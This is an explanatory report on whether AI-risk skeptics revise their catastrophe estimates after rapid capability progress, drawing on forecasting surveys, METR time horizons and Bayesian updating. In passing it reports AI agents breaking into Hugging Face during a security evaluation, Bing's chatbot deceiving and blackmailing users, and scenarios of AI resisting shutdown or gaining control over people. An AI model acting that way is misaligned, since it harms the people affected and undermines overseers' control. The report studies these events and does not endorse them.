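# Whether AI skeptics change their views on long-term risk after seeing rapid capability progress

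## What is being asked: which skeptics, which beliefs and what they see

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be. Some think it could well cause a global disaster, while others who have considered the same arguments think that very unlikely. The dispute predates today's AI systems, which have improved faster than many people on either side forecast. The question is whether the doubters have changed their views on the danger after seeing that improvement.

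In this report, a skeptic is someone who has considered the case for serious long-term danger from AI and rates that danger as low, while a concerned person rates it as substantial. Long-term risk means the chance that advanced AI causes a global or existential catastrophe, usually by 2100. Forecasting studies commonly define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

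Whether skeptics "change their views" depends on what they doubted, which belief changed and what they saw. Suppose one skeptic said in 2022 that AI would not write working software for decades. She now admits she was wrong, but still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Another skeptic always expected fast progress, and becomes worried only after AI agents break into a company's computers. Both have changed their minds after seeing what AI can do, but only the second has changed his estimate of long-term risk.

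### Four kinds of skeptic

Some skeptics think AI that can do most human intellectual work is a long way off, and so is any danger from it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared influential forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He called the systems impressive but far weaker than the forecasts imply, and he thinks the gap is growing. His argument leaves open how dangerous AI would be if the forecasts came true.

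Others doubt the danger. They may expect very capable AI, even soon, but see no reason why it would turn on people or escape their control. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a well-known version of this argument in *Scientific American* in September 2019. They argued that evolution gave humans a drive to dominate because it helped their ancestors survive, and that a machine can be intelligent without that drive.

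A third position is that AI may be powerful and may go wrong, but society would absorb the damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took this position in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that new methods spread through an economy only as fast as organisations and people can change, which leaves time to adapt. They wanted governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit damage and recover from it.

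Finally, some people accept that there is a risk but give other problems priority. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that killer robots might arrive in the far future, but he thought job losses deserved attention sooner.

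Ng's comparison also links two positions, one on priority and one on pace, because he gave the problem low priority on the grounds that it was distant. LeCun, too, has long doubted that the current kind of AI leads to human-level intelligence. Someone who holds several doubts can drop one and remain a skeptic.

### Four beliefs that can move separately

Much of the numerical evidence on these questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that collects forecasts and studies their accuracy. Many of its studies include superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, use that term for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, or who did very well on a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence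 now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That is a real advantage over a period of months, but nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100.

FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, asking it a new set of questions every month. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. According to Murphy and colleagues, FRI sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP therefore includes both skeptics and concerned people, and its averages combine their answers. FRI also asks the same people some of the questions again later, which can show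 whether individuals have changed their views.

LEAP's questions help to separate four beliefs that public debate tends to merge. One is the timeline, a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. These estimates depend heavily on the level chosen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Yet Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra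 in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time. The gap between 2026 and 2050 reflects disagreement about both AI and what counts as AGI.

Expected impact is a different belief. FRI measures it with the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The scale measures only the size of the impact, so a person who moves AI from 7 to 9 now expects a larger impact but may think it wonderful or terrible. In spring 2026 the experts' average rating was close to the level of electricity, and 57.5% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive.

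The probability of catastrophe is the belief closest to long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the LEAP experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A panel can expect AI to have an impact on the scale of electricity, think AGI more likely than not this century, and still put the probability of catastrophe in the low single digits. These are group figures, and individual members may combine the beliefs quite differently.

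Another belief concerns priority for action, meaning how much money, labour and political effort the problem deserves. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 2% can disagree completely about priority, since one may think that chance outranks everything else and the other may think it too speculative to plan for. An organisation's priorities can also shift without anyone revising a probability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records a 77% rise from January to September 2026 in the working weeks its researchers devoted to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. New hires account for part of the rise and transfers of existing staff for the rest. The rise is evidence of what OpenAI chose to do, but only weak evidence of what its researchers believe about catastrophe.

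### Kinds of exposure

Exposure means any encounter with evidence about AI systems. For most people it comes through news and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. This evidence reaches many people but is easy to misread, because a headline can give the score without the test conditions. People also choose which reports to trust. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania counts himself among those who regard AI as a normal technology. He writes that they prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. If he is right, the two camps may follow AI closely for years without seeing the same evidence.

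Skeptics get more direct evidence from using AI themselves, and what they learn depends on their work. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers on what they would trade to keep their best coding agents (AI systems that program by themselves) for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Skeptics at the two organisations could each learn something true from daily use and still form very different impressions of AI.

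In a staged demonstration, the presenter picks the tasks. When OpenAI presented Astra, it showed the model laying out circuit boards and putting working web applications online. The audience learns that the system can do such things, but very little about how often it fails.

Visitors to an AI laboratory can see things the public cannot, especially unreleased models. The fullest recent example is an investigation at the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, a German-language news report, the investigation lasted eleven weeks and drew on confidential research, interviews and performance data for unreleased models. METR concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial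 speed-up, so the findings apparently surprised specialists. Outside readers saw less, because the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

Real incidents, unlike all of these, show what AI systems do when nobody intended it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For someone who doubts the danger, such an event is more directly relevant than a higher test score because it is evidence about behaviour and control as well as skill. Safety work at OpenAI grew significantly faster after the company responded to the incident.

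Hearing an argument is different from observing capability progress. A person who reads for the first time why a machine might resist being switched off has observed nothing new, and the argument would have been as good or as bad ten years earlier. In practice, people usually encounter the two together. For example, thezvi reports METR's estimate of a speed-up, then argues from it that AI systems might be improving themselves without human help within a year, and that everyone would probably die if that happened so quickly. A reader who finishes the piece more worried may be responding to the estimate or to the reasoning, and researchers can't tell which from a later survey answer.

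### How fast the systems have improved

The most widely cited measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

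p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, *h* measures the difficulty of tasks. It is not the time for which an AI can work alone, although people often read it that way.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the estimates that METR (2026) published in January 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. By February 2026 the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is uncertain because there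 are too few long tasks. METR had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost all of it. In May METR marked every value above 16 hours as unreliable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation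 and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means METR's chart makes part of the early rise look more dramatic than it was, and the later rise deserves more weight than its slope suggests.

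A second measure, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently an AI system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to Live Science, this result depended on a harness, software that manages a model's memory and actions, which rival developers could not use. With the foundation's neutral harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large rise in six months, though the puzzles are far more orderly than the real world.

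Measurements of actual work also show progress, but from a lower level. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Those figures suggest that the agents would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human roughly two or three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that success rate at about 12 hours on METR's tasks eight months earlier. OpenAI measured its own agents with its own tasks and methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, a gap of that size supports Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, while a doubling of the success rate in seven months is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

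*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

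## How evidence of capability should affect an estimate of risk

The effect that rapid AI progress should have on someone's estimate of long-term risk depends on how likely she thought it was before seeing it, and how much more dangerous she thought it would be than slow progress. Two skeptics can therefore study the same METR chart, reason correctly and revise their estimates by very different amounts. Progress can also change the estimate indirectly, by making the people who predicted it more credible on other questions.

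### From capability to risk

Suppose that AI progress over the next few years will be either rapid or slow. The probability of a catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow).

P(catastrophe given rapid) is a conditional forecast, the probability a person gives on the assumption that progress is rapid. Evidence about capability bears mainly on P(rapid), and its effect on the total depends on the gap between the two conditional forecasts:

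change in total = change in P(rapid) × [P(catastrophe given rapid) − P(catastrophe given slow)].

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth wave of questions to its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. The median expert thought such a disaster likely, giving a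 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

In this illustrative example, the probability of rapid progress starts at 25% and rises to 60% after a run of impressive new systems. FRI's surveys use three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid), but the example merges the moderate one into the slow one.

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total when P(rapid) is 25% | Total when P(rapid) is 60% |
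|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | 2% | 10% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Skeptic about danger | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.125% | 0.16% |

The same news adds 2.8 percentage points to the median expert's estimate and 0.035 points to the skeptic's. The skeptic would only reach 0.2% even if he became certain of rapid progress. He thinks powerful AI would be safe, so its early arrival gives him little reason to worry, and his small revision is not a sign of stubbornness. A skeptic who instead doubts the pace of progress might share the median expert's conditional forecasts but give rapid progress only a 2% chance, which would put her initial estimate at about 2.2%. If she came to think rapid progress 60% likely, her estimate would roughly triple to 6.8%, but she would need much stronger evidence than the median expert to get that far.

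New systems can also change the conditional forecasts. If they prove easier to control than people feared, and the median expert halves her rapid-case risk from 10% to 5%, her total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8%. That is slightly below the 4.0% she started with, although she now thinks rapid progress is much more likely. If the systems prove harder to control and her rapid-case figure rises to 15%, the total is 9.8%. The Hugging Face break-in also bears on the conditional forecasts, but it happened a month after the ninth wave closed, so the panel's forecasts do not reflect it.

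The starting value of 25% has some basis in the panel's answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. This is an expected share of votes, not a probability. An expert who was sure that 23% would vote for the rapid scenario would give it no chance of winning a majority. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out. A 25% chance of rapid progress also fits the panel's overall risk forecast for 2050. If the risk by then is 5% with rapid progress and 1% without it, the total is 2%, which is the panel's figure. The match is only suggestive, because medians from separate questions need not obey the formula even when every individual's answers do.

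Moving from 25% to 60% takes strong evidence. The odds rise from 1:3 to 3:2, a factor of 4.5, so by Bayes' rule the evidence must be 4.5 times as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in one heading for slow progress. Evidence of that strength would raise the probability that the skeptic about pace gives to rapid progress only from 2% to about 8%, and her estimate of the risk from 2.2% to 2.7%. For her to reach 60%, the evidence would have to be more than 70 times as likely in the rapid world. How strongly any real result favours rapid progress depends partly on how demanding the rapid scenario is. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented economists with scenarios of this kind in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In their rapid scenario, AI systems in 2030 surpass people at most intellectual and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days,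 and robots can help in any home or factory. A record score in programming makes the intellectual half of that scenario more likely but is little evidence about the robots.

People also disagree about how likely the same evidence would be in a slow world. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (May 2026), Schubert argued that the revenue of AI companies is now better evidence than any benchmark, because customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about its value. He thinks that anyone who expects human-level AI to take very long must explain why this growth would slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard replied that narrow but useful products could earn the same money without leading to AGI, and that extending a trend without explaining its cause proves nothing. In Bayesian terms, Bouchard argues that the revenue would be almost as likely in a slow world as in a fast one. This objection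 is reasonable for the early years of growth, but it weakens as revenue keeps growing, because narrow products should eventually run out of new customers.

### Progress that a person already expected

If a person fully expected a new system, her estimate of risk already accounts for it, so its arrival should barely change that estimate. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

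Suppose the forecaster who starts at 4.0% is waiting for a new model's test results. She thinks a strong result is 90% likely if the world is heading for rapid progress and 80% likely otherwise, which makes it 82.5% likely overall. If the result is strong, her P(rapid) rises from 25% to about 27% and her estimate of the risk rises to 4.2%. If the result is weak, her P(rapid) falls to 14% and her estimate falls to 3.1%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is 4.0%, the same as her starting estimate. She can predict that her estimate will probably go up, but the unlikely larger fall offsets the likely small rise.

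Real results are often partly expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panellist who had given the median answer had some reason to be surprised that this came with more than seven months of the year left, but no reason to be surprised by the level. Only her surprise at the timing should have raised her P(rapid).

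In 2023 Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay about people who become much more worried each time a better model comes out. If they had expected the better model, he argued, they had reasoned badly either before or after its release. By the same principle, he concluded that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their estimate will one day grow *x*-fold. For example, someone whose estimate is 1% cannot consistently think it 20% likely that she will later be at 10%, because that possibility alone would bring the average of her expected future estimates to at least 2%.

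The limit is severe for confident skeptics. Carlsmith applied it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Going from that estimate to 1% after seeing an impressive new model would be a 50,000-fold increase, so someone with that estimate should have given beforehand less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of ever seeing such evidence. Few people are that sure about what the next AI model will be able to do. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone whose estimate is 99.99% should think there is less than a 1% chance that it will ever drop to 99%.

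A steady rise in worry can still be reasonable. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. She therefore has an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising her estimate to 10%. A skeptic who thinks that AGI will probably arrive this century, and that it carries a small risk, can likewise expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer. This also answers a complaint described in *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, that people whose worry about AI rises year after year should notice the trend and move straight to the estimate it is heading towards. Their worry may be rising because, as time passes, they see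 no evidence that AGI isn't coming. But the absence of a sign alone cannot justify the passenger raising her estimate from 8% to 50%.

Yet people do make jumps of that kind. Carlsmith thinks this is because they, like him, had never properly worked out how they would judge the danger if the technology were in front of them. He had once put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, with a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems exist, but he realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion. He corrected this conditional forecast and decided that his 5% was too low, though he had seen no new system in the meantime.

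It is harder to say whether the frightened judgement is the better one. A person with a fear of flying knows that she will feel in greater danger once she is on the plane, but she would be wrong to raise her estimate of the chance of a crash for that reason. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. This is sensible when exposure brings new information, such as how a system behaves when nobody is guiding it, but less convincing when it only makes a familiar fact vivid. If a skeptic becomes worried after seeing a model do what he had predicted, his new estimate may be better than his old one, but not because of the model's performance.

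### When capability does not bring the consequence

Under the formula, the risk can be small even when progress is rapid, and economists' forecasts give one reason why it might be. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and by only 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which is less than the average for 1951 to 1973. The median AI specialist expected 5.3% in the rapid scenario. No group's forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

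The economists' main explanation was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity, and AI also needs power stations, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues found that most of the spread in the forecasts of growth to 2030 came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI capability accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%. If disagreement about catastrophe divides the same way, better benchmark scores will settle very little of it, because people mostly disagree about what a given level of capability would lead to.

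There are reasons to discount these forecasts. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn the answers towards past growth rates. Respondents may also have pictured different machines when they read the description of rapid progress. Schubert suspects that many never fully took in the scenario, and he doubts that economists have studied AI and growth the way climate scientists have studied warming. His suspicion is plausible, since the economists still expected 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under a scenario in which machines can replace most workers. Bouchard complains more generally that small changes in the wording of such surveys can change the answers enormously, in one case by a factor of 750,000. The same doubt applies to the catastrophe forecasts in LEAP's ninth wave, especially the smallest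 ones.

Slow adoption also protects against some dangers better than others. It gives society time to respond when the harm comes from widespread use, as with job losses or gradual dependence on unreliable systems. It helps much less when a single group with access to a capable model could do the damage. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), studies one such danger. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts thought this chance would increase substantially if large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, reached certain scores on tests. FRI also asked how safeguards would change the risk, which a skeptic who trusts society to cope needs to know.

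A forecast of modest growth is compatible with a substantial risk of disaster. The 3.5% forecast is a median, and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could leave a median almost unchanged. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario than about the future in general. Their typical range for growth in the late 2040s in that scenario was 1% to 7% a year. Their forecasts are good evidence against the idea that great capability must transform the economy within a few years, but much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

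### Trusting the people who predicted the progress

Capability progress can also affect a skeptic's estimate through his opinion of other people. Dylan Matthews made this argument in 2026. As a journalist, he had attended a conference in 2015 held by effective altruists, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He came away afraid that speculation about AI was distracting them from poverty and animal suffering, and said so in an article for the news site Vox. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, now calls that judgement plainly wrong. He works for Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, which funds work on AI risk, so he is not a neutral witness. But his argument can be judged on its merits. Laid out in steps, it runs:

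1. By 2015 a small community held that AI might soon improve very quickly, change society drastically and bring serious dangers.
2. Most computer scientists, businesses and outside observers, including Matthews, did not expect this.
3. AI then improved much as the community had said it might, and some of its members have also made accurate short-term forecasts.
4. People who were right when most others were wrong deserve more trust than before on related questions.
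5. Their other predictions, including those about danger, therefore deserve a serious hearing even when they sound wild.

Matthews calls his trust a blunt heuristic and notes that members of the community disagree about a great deal. He still doubts that AI will soon raise economic growth to 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses the idea.

Matthews's evidence for the forecasting record is decent but selective. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews reports that it was heading for $650–700 billion. In these cases the forecasters were too cautious. Cotra's 2020 report on timelines, which Schubert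 cites for its median date of about 2052 for transformative AI, may also have been too cautious. However, Matthews chose his examples with hindsight, and he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists whose predictions often failed. A fair test would count every prediction by everyone in the community, and he doesn't attempt one.

The weakest step is inferring danger from rapid progress. Predicting rapid progress required believing that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better. Predicting a catastrophe also requires believing that very capable systems will pursue harmful aims or serve people who have them, and that nobody will stop them in time. Someone who foresaw the same progress but expected it to go well has an equally good record on pace, so that record is no reason to favor either view of the risk. A commenter on the forum copy of *The AI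 people have been right a lot* made the same distinction. He had thought AI would amount to nothing and now grants that the community was right about its trajectory, but he calls the effect on AI risk "a different debate".

The best reply concerns the reasons skeptics gave. Matthews rejected the case for danger in 2015 because mainstream institutions were not worried and because he distrusted any argument that required so much imagination, not because he had found a flaw in it. By the same two rules of thumb, he would have concluded that rapid progress was unlikely, which was wrong. Anyone who dismissed the danger on those grounds has therefore lost much of the support for that view. The reply does not work against a skeptic with a specific argument, such as LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, because the pace of progress does not refute that claim. It is also weak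 against skeptics who expected rapid progress, since they were right about the pace.

The community has also made predictions that fall between forecasts of the pace of progress and forecasts of danger. Carlsmith recalled in 2023 that its members had long worried about companies racing each other, AI systems behaving in strange and manipulative ways, and AI agents loose on the internet. By then Microsoft's chief executive had announced a race, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to deceive and blackmail users, and hobbyists had released crude autonomous agents. He added that some things had gone better than some pessimists expected, such as how much sympathy their concerns received. Predictions like these are better evidence about danger than forecasts of benchmark scores, but they are still weak evidence for a catastrophe, because many people could have foreseen commercial rivalry and misbehaving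 software.

Giving even a little weight to the concerned group's view can raise a skeptic's estimate more than capability progress does. In an earlier adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a skeptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and a concerned group put it at 20%. Suppose the skeptic in the table, whose estimate is 0.16% after seeing the evidence of progress, gives the concerned group's view a 5% chance of being right. Ignoring the difference between the two kinds of catastrophe, his estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.16% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.2%, seven times what it was. If he instead takes a weighted geometric average of the odds, another standard way to combine forecasts, the same 5% weight raises his estimate only to 0.21%.

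## What skeptical forecasters predicted and what they said would move them

The figures of 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for concerned people come from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2023. It followed a larger tournament that ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two projects show what skeptical forecasters expected before most of the recent progress and what they thought would change their minds.

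### The 2022 tournament

In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and discussed their reasons in teams. FRI rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so each side had an incentive to win the other over.

Organisers can reward accuracy only on questions that will soon have an answer. For distant questions, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about 2100, although they can all predict each other perfectly and still be wrong about the outcome.

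AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster's figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI than for the others. The two groups often agreed about what to expect in the next few years, so the gap did not come mainly from different short-term expectations.

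Several people tried to explain why neither side had persuaded the other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird, a participant, recalled that team members commented and messaged each other less as the tournament went on. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could see recent AI progress as hype, and was not ready to argue with them.

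### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

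The forecasts about AI could be wrong by years, as they were for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

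This supports the concerned side a little. Many skeptics argue that extinction by 2100 is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly, and on this question the more skeptical group expected much slower change than occurred. But the experts were also off by five years, and although they did better on this one mathematics contest, they were not more accurate across the 38 questions. The overall scores give no good reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.

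Rapid progress has not continued to surprise everyone. Cotra and Wildeford mostly forecast 2025 well, and the LEAP panel was close on the level of METR's time horizon, though not on its timing. Forecasting a few months ahead is easier than forecasting several years ahead, and these forecasters had already seen ChatGPT and its successors. A skeptic who corrected her expectations in 2023 might have found much of the later progress unsurprising. That progress would then have given her little reason to revise her risk estimate again, by conservation of expected evidence.

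### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and much more time, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe their disagreement fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change each other's views. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy funded the project.

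The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the world population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition excludes many disasters that would count as a global catastrophe in FRI's other surveys.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before it began, FRI asked the skeptics to read a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues that this century could be the most important in history. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and find questions that might settle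 their dispute.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

*Risk Analysis* published the study, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

Individual participants moved more than the medians suggest. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who only corrected a typo. Half of the 22 participants moved towards the other side, though often for reasons that had little to do with that side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave as a reason that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously since GPT-4's leap in capability. One of them went from 60% to 30%,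 partly for this reason.

The skeptics who became more worried gave different reasons. One went from 0.05% to 0.07% because AI was advancing faster than efforts to handle it responsibly. Another doubled her estimate, partly because she had learned how worried some of the technology's developers were, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The largest rise in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a skeptic who had started to worry about a transitional period in which AI systems are gaining control over people but are not yet clearly superior to them.

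During a call, one skeptic noticed that his risk estimate was inconsistent with how he expected it to change. He had put the risk at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. Asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change this estimate, he said perhaps 50%, and that any change would almost certainly be an increase. He then realised that his current estimate must be too low and multiplied it by ten. Later he raised it again to 0.0001%, admitting that there was very little logic behind the number. He corrected himself in the way Carlsmith recommends, without seeing any new AI system.

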